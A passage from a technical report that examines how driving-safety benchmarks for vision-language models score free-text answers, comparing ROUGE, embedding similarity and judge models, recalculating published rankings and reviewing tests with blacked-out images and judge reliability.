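With the detector, BERTScore and the F-score disagree on the order of 3 of the 15 pairs of models. Without it, they disagree on 5 (Kendall's τ = 0.33). Without the detector, SmolVLM has the second-best BERTScore but the second-worst F-score. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a model can pick the right category and explain it badly. Still, a well-worded explanation is weak evidence that a small model has found the right hazards.

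The two measures agree on larger differences. InternVL-3 1B scored lowest on both, and all six models scored higher on both when the detector was added. However, Gemma-3's BERTScore rose from 0.63 to 0.82 with the detector even though its recall on hazards fell from 57.0% to 43.7%. Its precision rose from 24.5% to 60.1%, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more real hazards. A safety manager might not accept that tradeoff, and could not see it from BERTScore alone.

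BERTScores from the two studies are not comparable, although both used RoBERTa-large. Raw scores from that model are around 0.83 even for random sentences, so an average of 0.46 can't be an ordinary raw score. Rescaling or scoring missing explanations as 0 could explain it.

### Tests on safety answers from vision-language models

No published study appears to have tested both ROUGE and an embedding score against expert ratings of vision-language models' answers about hazards or safe conduct. The medical study by Yim and colleagues comes closest in method, and it found poor agreement with human ratings for single answers.

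For driving, the nearest evidence comes from *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Human raters scored 17 models' answers to questions about short driving videos, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. Three overlap scores, BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, had Pearson correlations between 0.878 and 0.891 with these averages. ROUGE also counts shared words, so it would probably do about as well, but the study didn't include it or any embedding score.

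LingoQA also introduces Lingo-Judge, a small classifier trained on answers that people had marked right or wrong. Its model-level correlation with human ratings was 0.993, and it classified 95% of unseen single answers correctly. The paper reports no accuracy on single answers for the overlap scores, so a correlation of nearly 0.9 is again evidence only about averages.

More recent safety studies have compared judge models, rather than word overlap or embedding similarity, with human judgement. *From Sports to Safety* (2026) compared a judge model with human experts on accident videos. The model and the experts agreed on 94% of answers about whether a hazard was present, but on only 83% about its direct physical cause. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between its judge model's scores and the average of three human raters'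 scores.

*Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) rejected ROUGE and BERTScore because a driver needs a warning that is clear and suits the urgency of the situation, and overlap in words or meaning measures neither quality. Instead, three people, including a professional driver with over 15 years' experience, rated 100 warnings for 50 scenes. Those ratings could also provide a small test of both scores if someone wrote reference warnings for the scenes.

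A larger test could use the design of *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021), which compared ROUGE, BERTScore and other scores with how well people found their way using each instruction. It calculated Kendall's τ separately for choosing the better of two instructions and the better of two models.

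## How two driving-safety benchmarks combine the scores

Benchmark designers have no expert ratings of answers about hazards to guide them, so they have to choose the weights of ROUGE and SemScore themselves. SemScore makes up 70% of the free-text score in IDKB and apparently a third in SafeDrive228K, with the rest split equally between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L in both. This difference in weights is large enough to change which model comes first.

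### IDKB

IDKB has just over a million entries from 15 countries. Theory tests supply 84% of them, simulated road scenes 11%, and driving handbooks 5%. Lu and colleagues used the handbook entries only for training. Multiple-choice questions outnumber open ones by more than four to one.

One open question from Japan asks when a driver at a junction may use a lane marked for another direction. The reference answer allows it when an emergency vehicle is approaching or roadworks leave no other way through. Some references are less useful, and changing the weights of the scores can't correct for a faulty one. For a Spanish question about what decides whether a sign applies to a lorry with a two-axle trailer, the reference is "Reposapiés laterales" (side footrests), which doesn't seem to answer it.

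The dataset covers nine languages, but all the open questions in the test set are in English, so comparing ROUGE between languages is not a problem for the published free-text scores.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 13 open-source models. They combine the three scores like this:

free-text score = 0.15 × ROUGE-1 + 0.15 × ROUGE-L + 0.70 × SemScore

On the driving-test questions, GPT-4o scores 0.29, 0.27 and 0.65, which the formula combines into 0.54. The formula also reproduces the published free-text scores of the other 14 models.

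They gave SemScore a high weight because ROUGE handles paraphrases poorly, and they wanted the total to "better capture human-like evaluation". However, they didn't collect human ratings of the models' answers, so they couldn't check whether it does. Their reason also supports other high weights, and they don't explain why they chose 0.70 over 0.60 or 0.90.

### SafeDrive228K

SafeDrive228K has three parts.

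| Part | Material | Questions | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 9,331 videos of real accidents | 102,000 | Preventing the accident, right of way, what to do afterwards |
| Corner cases | 9,768 pictures of rare hazards | 69,000 | Recognising and locating objects, avoiding danger |
| Everyday safety knowledge | About 26,000 pictures | 57,000 | Rules, signs and safe conduct |

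The everyday part includes driving-test questions from IDKB, which Ye and colleagues translated into English where necessary. The same answer to the same question could therefore get different scores on the two benchmarks.

For the accidents and rare hazards, Ye and colleagues generated the questions and reference answers automatically. GPT-4o mini then checked the reference answers for logical consistency, and ten experts with driving experience reviewed the ones flagged as unreasonable. The experts didn't review the tested models' answers, so their work can't show whether the scoring agrees with human judgement.

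Ye and colleagues tested five open-source models with at most 7 billion parameters, a size they considered realistic for a computer in a car. They ran each model with and without retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the question. The passages came from traffic laws, driving guides and manuals on responding to accidents.

They name the three free-text scores but not their weights. A plain mean fits all ten rows of their results to within 0.01 on a 100-point scale:

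free-text score = (ROUGE-1 + ROUGE-L + SemScore) / 3

A plain mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and SemScore gives word overlap two thirds of the weight and SemScore one third, because ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L measure nearly the same thing.

### How the weights change the ranking

The last column of this table shows the ten SafeDrive228K results recalculated with IDKB's weights. Neither paper makes this comparison. These scores, and the other results below that go beyond the published totals, were calculated for this report from the figures in the papers.

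| Model | Retrieval | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | SemScore | Published free-text score | With IDKB's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 15.31 | 14.01 | 51.33 | 26.88 | 40.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 19.25 | 16.99 | 55.33 | 30.52 | 44.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 16.57 | 14.91 | 56.79 | 29.42 | 44.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 20.05 | 18.32 | 58.04 | 32.14 | 46.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | No | 8.14 | 7.25 | 44.85 | 20.08 | 33.70 |
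| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | Yes | 15.88 | 14.30 | 46.79 | 25.65 | 37.28 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | No | 14.08 | 13.04 | 51.90 | 26.34 | 40.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Yes | 20.78 | 19.34 | 56.67 | 32.26 | 45.69 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | No | 15.45 | 14.18 | 53.90 | 27.84 | 42.17 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Yes | 18.20 | 16.78 | 56.63 | 30.53 | 44.89 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B with retrieval has the highest published score, 32.26, compared with 32.14 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With IDKB's weights, Qwen comes first with 46.38, compared with 45.69 for LLaVA. LLaVA's answers share slightly more words with the references, while Qwen's have a higher SemScore.

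It is easy to find the weight at which the order changes. Let w be the weight of SemScore, with the rest split equally between the two ROUGE scores. LLaVA leads by 0.875 on the average of the ROUGE scores, and Qwen leads by 1.37 on SemScore. The models tie when:

(1 − w) × 0.875 = w × 1.37

This gives w = 0.39. The plain mean gives SemScore a weight of 0.33, just below that, so LLaVA wins narrowly. Averaging SemScore with only one of the ROUGE scores would raise SemScore's weight to 0.50 and put Qwen first. The published order of the top two therefore depends on counting word overlap twice.

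IDKB's weights also reverse two other pairs. One reversal affects Ye and colleagues' claim that retrieval can bring a 3B model up to the level of a 7B one. In the published free-text scores, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with retrieval is ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without it, by 30.52 to 29.42. With IDKB's weights, the 3B model is slightly behind, by 44.17 to 44.48. The 3B model with retrieval also has slightly higher multiple-choice accuracy, which still supports the claim. The other reversal is between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, both without retrieval. The remaining 42 of the 45 pairs keep their order.

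Using the plain mean also changes the ranking of models on IDKB's driving-test results. Lu and colleagues report scores of 0.35 for VisualGLM-6B and 0.32 for BLIP2, but their plain means are 0.21 and 0.22. Monkey-chat moves ahead of XComposer2 and DeepSeek-VL-7B, which both beat it in the published results.

Most of these reversals involve small gaps. LLaVA's lead of 0.12 points and Qwen's lead of about 0.7 with the other weights are both very weak evidence that the leading model gives better answers. Neither paper reports a margin of error for its free-text scores.

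The weights have a much larger effect on the level of the scores. The same answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with retrieval get 32.14 or 46.38, depending on the formula. GPT-4o's 0.54 on IDKB would fall to 0.40 under the plain mean. Much of the gap between the published totals comes from the weights, so the totals alone don't show that SafeDrive228K's open questions are much harder.

Recalculating the totals with the same weights makes them more comparable, but not fully comparable. Only Lu and colleagues name their embedding model, and neither paper specifies whether its ROUGE scores are recall or F-scores, or which software package produced them.

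### What drives the differences between models

A score's weight doesn't show how much it affects the ranking, because that depends on how much the score varies between models. If every model got a SemScore of 50, SemScore would add a lot to the totals but wouldn't change the order.

Across the ten SafeDrive228K rows, the average SemScore is 53.2, compared with 16.4 for ROUGE-1 and 14.9 for ROUGE-L. SemScore therefore supplies 63% of the average total under the plain mean. But the standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread, are much closer together: 4.26 for SemScore, 3.46 for ROUGE-1 and 3.21 for ROUGE-L. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight gives a rough measure of influence on the ranking:

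SemScore's share of the spread = 4.26 / (4.26 + 3.46 + 3.21) = 39%

| | Share of the average total from SemScore | Share of the spread from SemScore |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 63% | 39% |
| IDKB's weights | 89% | 75% |

Most of a model's published free-text score on SafeDrive228K comes from SemScore, but most of the difference between models comes from ROUGE. The ten rows cover only five models, each tested twice, and these shares would change with a different set of models.

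The high average also makes weak models look better than they are. Without retrieval, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B gets 22.9% of the single-answer multiple-choice questions right, which is about what guessing among four options would get. Yet its SemScore is 44.85, about 13 points below the best in the table. Much of that score probably comes from answers that are about driving but incorrect.

### What a higher score means

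Retrieval raised the free-text score of all five models, but the gains came from different places.

| Model | Gain in ROUGE-1 | Gain in ROUGE-L | Gain in SemScore | Gain in plain mean | Share of gain from ROUGE | Gain with IDKB's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.94 | 2.98 | 4.00 | 3.64 | 63% | 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.48 | 3.41 | 1.25 | 2.71 | 85% | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 7.74 | 7.05 | 1.94 | 5.58 | 88% | 3.58 |
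| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6.70 | 6.30 | 4.77 | 5.92 | 73% | 5.29 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2.75 | 2.60 | 2.73 | 2.69 | 66% | 2.71 |

ROUGE has two thirds of the weight in the plain mean, so if it supplies about 67% of a gain, ROUGE and SemScore rose by similar amounts. For LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, ROUGE supplied 88% of the gain. The model's ROUGE-1 score almost doubled, while its SemScore rose by less than two points.

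One possible reason is that the model copied phrases from the retrieved passages. Laws and driving guides use many of the same fixed expressions as driving-test answers, so copying would raise ROUGE even if the advice were no better. Another possible reason is that its answers became closer in length to the reference answers. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the model's multiple-choice accuracy also rose, from 20.27% to 29.71%. Comparing a sample of its answers with and without retrieval would show how much of the free-text gain came from better advice.

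Lu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on IDKB and report large improvements, but for free text they give only the combined score. XComposer2's score on the driving-test questions rose from 0.41 to 0.52. That increase could come from SemScore rising by 0.16 with no change in ROUGE, or from both ROUGE scores rising by 0.37 with no change in SemScore, if the model had learned the references' phrasing.

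Both explanations are probably partly true. XComposer2's multiple-choice accuracy on the driving-test questions rose from 0.14 to 0.51, so the model did learn more about driving, or at least about driving tests. But fine-tuning on a benchmark's training data also teaches a model the benchmark's style, and the combined score can't separate the two effects.

### The dangerous crosswalk answer under each formula

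The crosswalk question also provides a test of the weights. Answer B, the dangerous one, leads answer A, the correct one, by 0.51 on ROUGE-1 and 0.60 on ROUGE-L, or 1.10 in total before rounding. For A to get the higher combined score, its SemScore must exceed B's by more than:

required lead = (1 − w) / (2w) × 1.10

With the plain mean, w is 1/3 and the required lead is 1.10. Even if A had a perfect SemScore of 1, B's would have to be below −0.10, which is very unlikely for two sentences about stopping at the same crosswalk.

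With IDKB's weights, the required lead falls to 0.24. Even if A's SemScore were perfect, B's would have to be below 0.76, and a paraphrase with almost no shared words won't get a perfect score. Negation lowered the similarity by only 0.14 in the tests by Anschütz and colleagues, so both benchmarks would probably score the dangerous answer above the correct one.

If SemScore's weight were raised to 0.90, A would need a smaller lead of 0.06. If the embedding model places B closer to the reference than A, no positive weights will put A first.

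Adding the second reference, "Brake and wait, because someone is walking across the road", would help more than changing the weights. With IDKB's weights, A would then need a SemScore lead of only 0.04, and its SemScore should also rise because the new reference is so similar to A.

### Several references in one total

IDKB uses extra references that GPT-4o reworded. Lu and colleagues take the highest ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and SemScore separately, so the three scores in one total can come from different references.

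This invented example shows the effect:

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | SemScore | Total with IDKB's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with reference 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Compared with reference 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Highest value of each score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The answer gets 0.81, although its total is below 0.70 against either reference. Taking the maximum separately never lowers a total, but it can raise some answers' totals more than others and so change rankings.

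The problem is probably limited in IDKB, because the extra references are meant to be paraphrases. It would be more serious if the references recommended different actions. For example, if one said to brake in lane and another said to move onto the hard shoulder, an answer could get its ROUGE score from one and its SemScore from the other without properly giving either piece of advice.

Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the meaning when rewording but to simplify sentences that were too long. If a simplified reference leaves out a hazard, an answer that omits the same hazard can match it closely and still score high. Lu and colleagues screened the reworded material by hand, which should have caught some of these cases.

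GPT-4o is also one of the tested models, so it may gain from references in its own style. It leads Gemini 1.5 Flash, the next best model, by 0.10 on each of the three free-text scores. Style can't explain its whole advantage, because GPT-4o also leads on multiple-choice driving-test questions, by 0.53 to 0.41.

### Adding multiple-choice accuracy

Both benchmarks combine the free-text score with multiple-choice accuracy to get a headline number. Lu and colleagues average the two for the driving-test questions, do the same for the road scenes, and then average the results. In terms of the original scores, this gives:

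IDKB score = 0.50 × accuracy + 0.35 × SemScore + 0.075 × ROUGE-1 + 0.075 × ROUGE-L

Here, each score is the average of its values on the driving-test questions and on the road scenes. Open questions make up less than a fifth of the dataset but count for half of the headline score.

SemScore is high even for weak models, so averaging the scores can hide poor accuracy. DeepSeek-VL-7B answers only 10% of the multiple-choice driving-test questions correctly, but its free-text score of 0.41 raises its average for that part to 0.26. SemScore alone contributes about 0.18 of the 0.26.

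The free-text score also separates models poorly on the road scenes, where both kinds of question ask about traffic signs. Seven models have free-text scores between 0.58 and 0.60, but their multiple-choice accuracy ranges from 0.40 for CogVLM to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The free-text score may be too high for descriptions that follow the references' template but name the wrong sign. It is also possible, though less likely, that CogVLM describes signs almost as well as GPT-4o and only struggles with the multiple-choice format.

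For SafeDrive228K, Ye and colleagues say they weight the multiple-choice and open scores by the number of questions of each kind. The result is the SafeDrive Score. A weighted mean must lie between its two parts, but three of the ten published scores are higher than both:

| Model | Retrieval | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-text score | SafeDrive Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | No | 20.27 | 20.08 | 20.57 |
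| Phi-4-multimodal | No | 41.02 | 27.84 | 43.16 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Yes | 51.41 | 30.53 | 51.55 |

The other seven rows don't fit a single weighting either. Multiple choice would need a weight of 66% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B without retrieval and 95% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B with retrieval, but the weights should be the same for every model that answers the same questions.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the preprint's record from July 2025, posted by Ye and colleagues, lists only the original version. One possible cause is that they calculated each column separately for the three parts of the benchmark and then averaged the parts equally. An invented benchmark with two parts shows how this could produce such totals:

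| | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-text score | Total weighted by questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 56 |
| Part 2 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 40 | 38 |
| Equal average of the parts | | | 40 | 30 | 47 |

The model does better on the more common kind of question in each part, so its average total is higher than both of its other averages. The same process could explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B without retrieval has a higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions overall (61.90%) than on either single-answer questions (61.42%) or multiple-answer questions (58.70%).

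Some of the published averages support this explanation. Without retrieval, the models average 40.31 on accidents, 45.02 on corner cases and 40.71 on everyday knowledge. The equal average of these is 42.01, and the five SafeDrive Scores average 42.02. Weighting the parts by their number of questions would give 41.84. But the reported gains from retrieval average 9.36 points across the three parts, while the SafeDrive Scores rise by an average of 9.16, so equal averaging can't explain all the published figures.

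There may also be a copying error. The SafeDrive Score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with retrieval is 60.18 for the whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues report the same score for that model in a separate test, which used a simpler retrieval method and only a tenth of the everyday-knowledge questions. The match could be a coincidence.

Multiple-choice accuracy largely determines the SafeDrive ranking. It ranges from 20% to 66% across the ten rows, while the free-text scores range only from 20 to 32. Ranking by multiple-choice accuracy alone gives the same order as the SafeDrive Score for 41 of the 45 pairs of rows. Changing the weights of ROUGE and SemScore would therefore affect the SafeDrive ranking much less than the free-text ranking.

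### The DriveLM challenge

A third driving benchmark, DriveLM, gives most of the weight for language to a judge model. Its questions cover what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. OpenDriveLab's *Leaderboard (Server remains active)* lists 152 teams in a challenge based on it, but doesn't give the scoring formula. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Object Detection Modality into Visual Language Model*, tested their own model on the challenge and printed the formula in full:

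final score = 0.4 × ChatGPT grade / 100 + 0.2 × match / 100 + 0.2 × accuracy + 0.2 × language score

language score = (average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 + ROUGE-L + CIDEr / 10) / 3

The language score contains only overlap scores. ROUGE-L counts for about 7% of the final score, and there is no embedding score.

Results from one of the prize-winning teams support the formula. Li, Li and Lu (2024), in *Driving with InternVL*, report a final score of 0.6002 for their best single model, and the formula gives exactly the same score from that model's component scores. It would give 0.6125 if CIDEr were not divided by 10. For their other two models, the formula comes within about 0.002 of the published totals.

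Each component mainly applies to certain questions. According to *LMAD* (2025), accuracy is for choice and yes/no questions, the ChatGPT grade is mainly for planning, the language score is for describing what is on the road, and the match score is for finding the important objects. *Prune2Drive* (2025) uses the same four weights and includes the instruction given to ChatGPT, which is to grade out of 100 how close the answer is to the correct one.

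The two papers use the same weights but calculate the match score differently. *Prune2Drive* uses the overlap between boxes drawn around objects, while He and colleagues use the distance between points in the answer and the reference.

The winning team's results also show how much the weight of the ChatGPT grade matters. An earlier version of their model, trained on about a tenth of the data, did better on accuracy, match and every overlap score. The later version got the higher final score because its ChatGPT grade was higher, at 65.25 to 59.98. If the other three components shared the remaining weight equally, the earlier version would come out ahead at any ChatGPT weight below about 0.22.

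He and colleagues submitted the reference answers to the scoring program. On a sample of 66 questions, these perfect answers scored only 0.90. ChatGPT's grade, match, accuracy and ROUGE-L were at their maximum, but BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were almost zero, and CIDEr divided by 10 was only 0.19. The usual software gives near-zero values for these BLEU scores when answers are one word long, because a single word contains no sequences of two or more words. On questions like these, part of the language score depends on the length of the reference answer, and no model can earn full marks.

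## Whether the answer came from the image, and what judge models add

None of the free-text scores in these benchmarks depends on the image. ROUGE and SemScore compare the answer only with the reference text, so a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer based on the scene. Driving questions are often easy to guess, because "slow down and watch for pedestrians" is sensible advice on most streets.

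### Scores with the picture blacked out

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do when they can only guess. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs. Its core is 1,261 questions about 200 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and the rest involve damaged versions of the pictures. They tested 12 vision-language models under 17 conditions: the original pictures, 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera), and completely black images.

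On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, adding fog to the images cut human accuracy from 93% to 33%, although these figures come from only 15 scenes. GPT-4o scored 59% with clear images, 61% with fog and 59.5% with black images.

The open questions gave a similar result. Planning questions ask what the car should do, and prediction questions ask which objects the driver should notice next and how to respond. A judge model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded the answers out of 100. With black images, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.75 to 73.21 on planning and from 51.30 to 49.05 on prediction, so it kept more than 95% of its score on both.

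The table shows planning results for six of the models, with ROUGE-L also on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Judge, with image | Judge, black image | ROUGE-L, with image | ROUGE-L, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.75 | 73.21 | 6.54 | 6.42 |
| DriveLM | 68.71 | 65.24 | 53.12 | 46.83 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 61.30 | 53.35 | 12.26 | 13.17 |
| InternVL2 8B | 53.27 | 34.56 | 4.06 | 9.45 |
| Dolphins | 52.91 | 60.98 | 12.90 | 14.82 |
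| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.27 | 27.58 | 5.69 | 7.75 |

ROUGE-L was an even poorer sign of whether a model had used the picture. Eight of 11 models had a higher ROUGE-L with black images than with real ones. This count excludes Oryx, whose published planning figures are identical to its prediction figures and are probably a copying error. With black images, InternVL2's ROUGE-L more than doubled while its judged score fell by almost 19 points. Its answers may have been shorter when it had no scene to describe.

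Xie and colleagues did not test an embedding score, but it would probably have the same weakness, because a guess about how to pass a parked car is on the same subject as the reference answer whether or not the model saw the car.

Some of the guessing relies on clues in the questions. DriveBench identifies each object by a code that gives the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model can often guess from this code how the object is moving. Choosing a common answer also helps. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% on the questions about movement under every condition, apparently by always choosing "Going ahead". GPT-4o scored only nine points higher, at 59%.

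In one planning example, the question is what the car should do about an object behind it and to the left, and the reference answer is to keep going at the same speed. Given the picture, Qwen2-VL-72B confused a motorcycle with a stop sign and recommended stopping. Given a black image instead, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and recommended slowing down or stopping. Both answers contradict the reference, but the judge gave 43 to the answer made with the picture and 77 to the one made with the black image.

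A model can also score higher by guessing than by saying it cannot tell. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, LLaVA-NeXT's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Some models then replied that they could not answer from a damaged image, which may be the safest response but earns no marks.

### A learned answer template

In the table, "DriveLM" is a model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the DriveLM dataset. It had by far the highest ROUGE-L on both planning and prediction, but its judge score on prediction was 44.33, below GPT-4o (51.30) and Qwen2-VL-72B (49.35). Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had mainly taught the model an answer template.

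The black-image results support their explanation. Given only black images, DriveLM still got a ROUGE-L of 46.83 on planning, about seven times GPT-4o's score with the real images. But DriveBench's scenes come from the training part of the DriveLM dataset, so the model may also have memorised some of the answers. The judge also ranked DriveLM second on planning, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B, so the judge's results and ROUGE-L don't always conflict for this model.

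The judge and ROUGE-L disagree more on individual answers. The judge's grades varied widely among open answers with a ROUGE-L of about 0.2, because ROUGE-L gives no extra weight to the object or action that decides whether an answer is right.

### How a judge model works

*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) reproduces the instructions that the driving benchmark DriveLMM-o1 uses for its judge model, GPT-4o mini. The judge receives the question, the tested model's response, and the reference answer with the human-written reasoning behind it, and gives marks from 1 to 10 on several criteria. For traffic rules, 9 or 10 means that the response is fully legal and safe, 5 or 6 that it contains some inaccuracies, and 1 or 2 that it encourages highly unsafe driving.

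The judge must return one number per criterion and an overall score in a fixed format, and the program rejects incomplete replies. The judge runs at temperature 0, so it always picks its most likely next word, which makes repeated grades more consistent.

Unlike ROUGE and SemScore, a marking scheme like this can penalize an answer for being dangerous. The crosswalk answer that tells the driver not to slow down should get 1 or 2 for traffic rules, however many words it shares with the reference.

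The grade depends heavily on the input to the judge model. Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo grade one GPT-4o answer three times with the same marking scheme. The answer advised slowing down or stopping for a turning truck, while the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed.

| Material given to the judge | Marks for the action, out of 40 | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and answer | 35 | 86 |
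| Reference, answer and question | 25 | 65 |
| Reference, answer, question and description of the object | 20 | 60 |

Xie and colleagues consider the lower grades more accurate. Even the lowest is half marks for an action that contradicts the reference. The reference may also have been wrong, and the truck may really have been blocking the road, but a judge that can't see the picture can't check.

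The marking scheme can also cause errors. For DriveBench's open perception questions, 20 of the 100 marks are for concise, clear writing and 10 are for grammar, so a fluent answer can earn up to 30 marks without identifying anything. Another 20 marks are for predicting motion. On one example question, all four models lost those 20 marks for not mentioning motion, although it asked only for the important objects in the scene.

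GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when DriveBench appeared in January 2025, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current judges. But with a better judge, evaluators would still need to test models without the image, because a guess that matches the reference is correct and should get full marks.

### A judge trained on driving answers

Lingo-Judge, the small classifier that Marcu and colleagues trained for LingoQA, is a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa. It receives the question, a person's answer and the model's answer, but not the video, and returns the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, so the program makes both comparisons and keeps the higher probability:

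score = max over j of F(question, model's answer, human answer j)

Lingo-Judge can detect several errors that overlap and embedding scores tend to miss. The table compares it with CIDEr, an overlap score that gives rare phrases more weight. Some answers are shortened.

| Human answer | Model's answer | CIDEr | Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights are green | Lights are red | 329.36 | 0.05 |
| I can see 3 cyclists | I can see two cyclists. | 150.29 | 0.05 |
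| Passing the cyclist on the right at the same speed | Passing the cyclist on the left | 349.52 | 0.10 |
| None | There are no cars driving in my direction. | 0.11 | 0.96 |

CIDEr scores the three wrong answers far higher than the correct one. GPT-4, which Marcu and colleagues also tried as a judge, graded the four answers 0, 1, 2 and 4 out of 5. They told it to show empathy and give marks for partly correct answers, which may be why overtaking on the wrong side still earned 2. Partial credit is reasonable for homework, but a safety benchmark needs a stricter rule for answers that would put someone in danger.

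Lingo-Judge agreed with people on 95.0% of single answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 90.6%. At the model level, their Spearman correlations with human ratings were 0.950 and 0.941, a difference too small to matter much with only 17 models.

Lingo-Judge is much less reliable on answers in an unfamiliar style. People gave answers from the model FUYU an average score of 17.7%, but Lingo-Judge gave them 45.4%, mainly because it overrated long, incorrect ones. It agreed with people on only 65% of FUYU's answers, compared with about 82% of GPT-4V's. Anyone using Lingo-Judge in a benchmark for new kinds of model would need to check its reliability again.

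### How well newer judges agree with people

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested whether judge models could choose the better of two responses to a picture and a question. The best judges were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The safety part of the test covered bias and hateful content rather than physical hazards.

More recent judges do well when they have a reference answer. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several judges with people on 100 answers about unusual driving situations. DeepSeek-V3 agreed most closely with people, with a kappa of 0.96. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) used a majority vote of three judges to mark answers to visual questions that require outside knowledge, and experts agreed with the vote on 99% of 900 answers.

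Agreement was lower when the judge had to decide whether advice was safe. *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday conversations that include pictures, and its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human safety verdict in 269 of 300 cases, or 89.7%. That is still far better than ROUGE or BERTScore has done on single answers in comparable tests. But if 5% of answers are dangerous, a judge that calls all of them safe and marks the rest correctly will still agree with people 95% of the time.

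How people check a judge also affects the result. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four annotators rated how appropriate the judge's grades were, and the correlation was 0.82. People who have already seen a grade may be inclined to accept it. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* avoided this by hiding both the judge's scores and the models' names from its three annotators.

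Two judge models can give similar scores that don't match human scores. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) tested judges on files that AI agents had produced for office tasks. On visual files, the scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.866, but Sonnet's correlation with human scores was −0.259, compared with 0.790 on text files. The human comparison covered only 24 files of each kind, so both correlations with human scores are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to make agreement between judges poor evidence that their scores are right.

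### Judges that see the picture

Giving the judge the picture may help it catch answers that don't fit the scene. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that received the picture, the question and an answer, but no reference answer. The pictures were medical images, charts and scenes that often cause models to describe things that aren't there.

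On average, the judges rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers. The rate fell to 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible explanation, and to 28.6% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as ordinary explanations.

The judges also accepted more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and accuracy alone would not have shown most of the problem. Explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

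These were hard questions, and two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. A reference should make a judge's task easier, but Cai and colleagues didn't test whether it removes the effect. The effect is a concern for driving benchmarks because many require models to explain their advice, and DriveBench gives marks for the explanation itself.

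### Cost, changing versions and bias

Judge models are slower than other scoring methods. GPT-4 took 812 seconds to mark LingoQA's 500 test questions, and 3,016 seconds when it first had to work out how to assess each answer. Lingo-Judge took 10.5 seconds. At those speeds, the 128,000 answers in the earlier IDKB estimate would take GPT-4 about 58 hours and Lingo-Judge about 45 minutes. A rate limit on Marcu and colleagues' requests caused much of GPT-4's delay, so a current judge could be much faster.

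For simple verdicts, a smaller judge model can be nearly as good as a larger one. *VISTAQA* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with people's on 250 answers to visual questions. Qwen2.5-14B, which researchers can run on their own computers, had a kappa of 0.840, while the much larger GPT-5.4 had 0.864. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer gave a kappa of 0.

Running an open model also avoids version changes, because researchers can keep the same copy for years. A new version of a commercial judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In tests by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini 17.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna 28.1%. Switching between these judges could change a benchmark's scores for the same answers.

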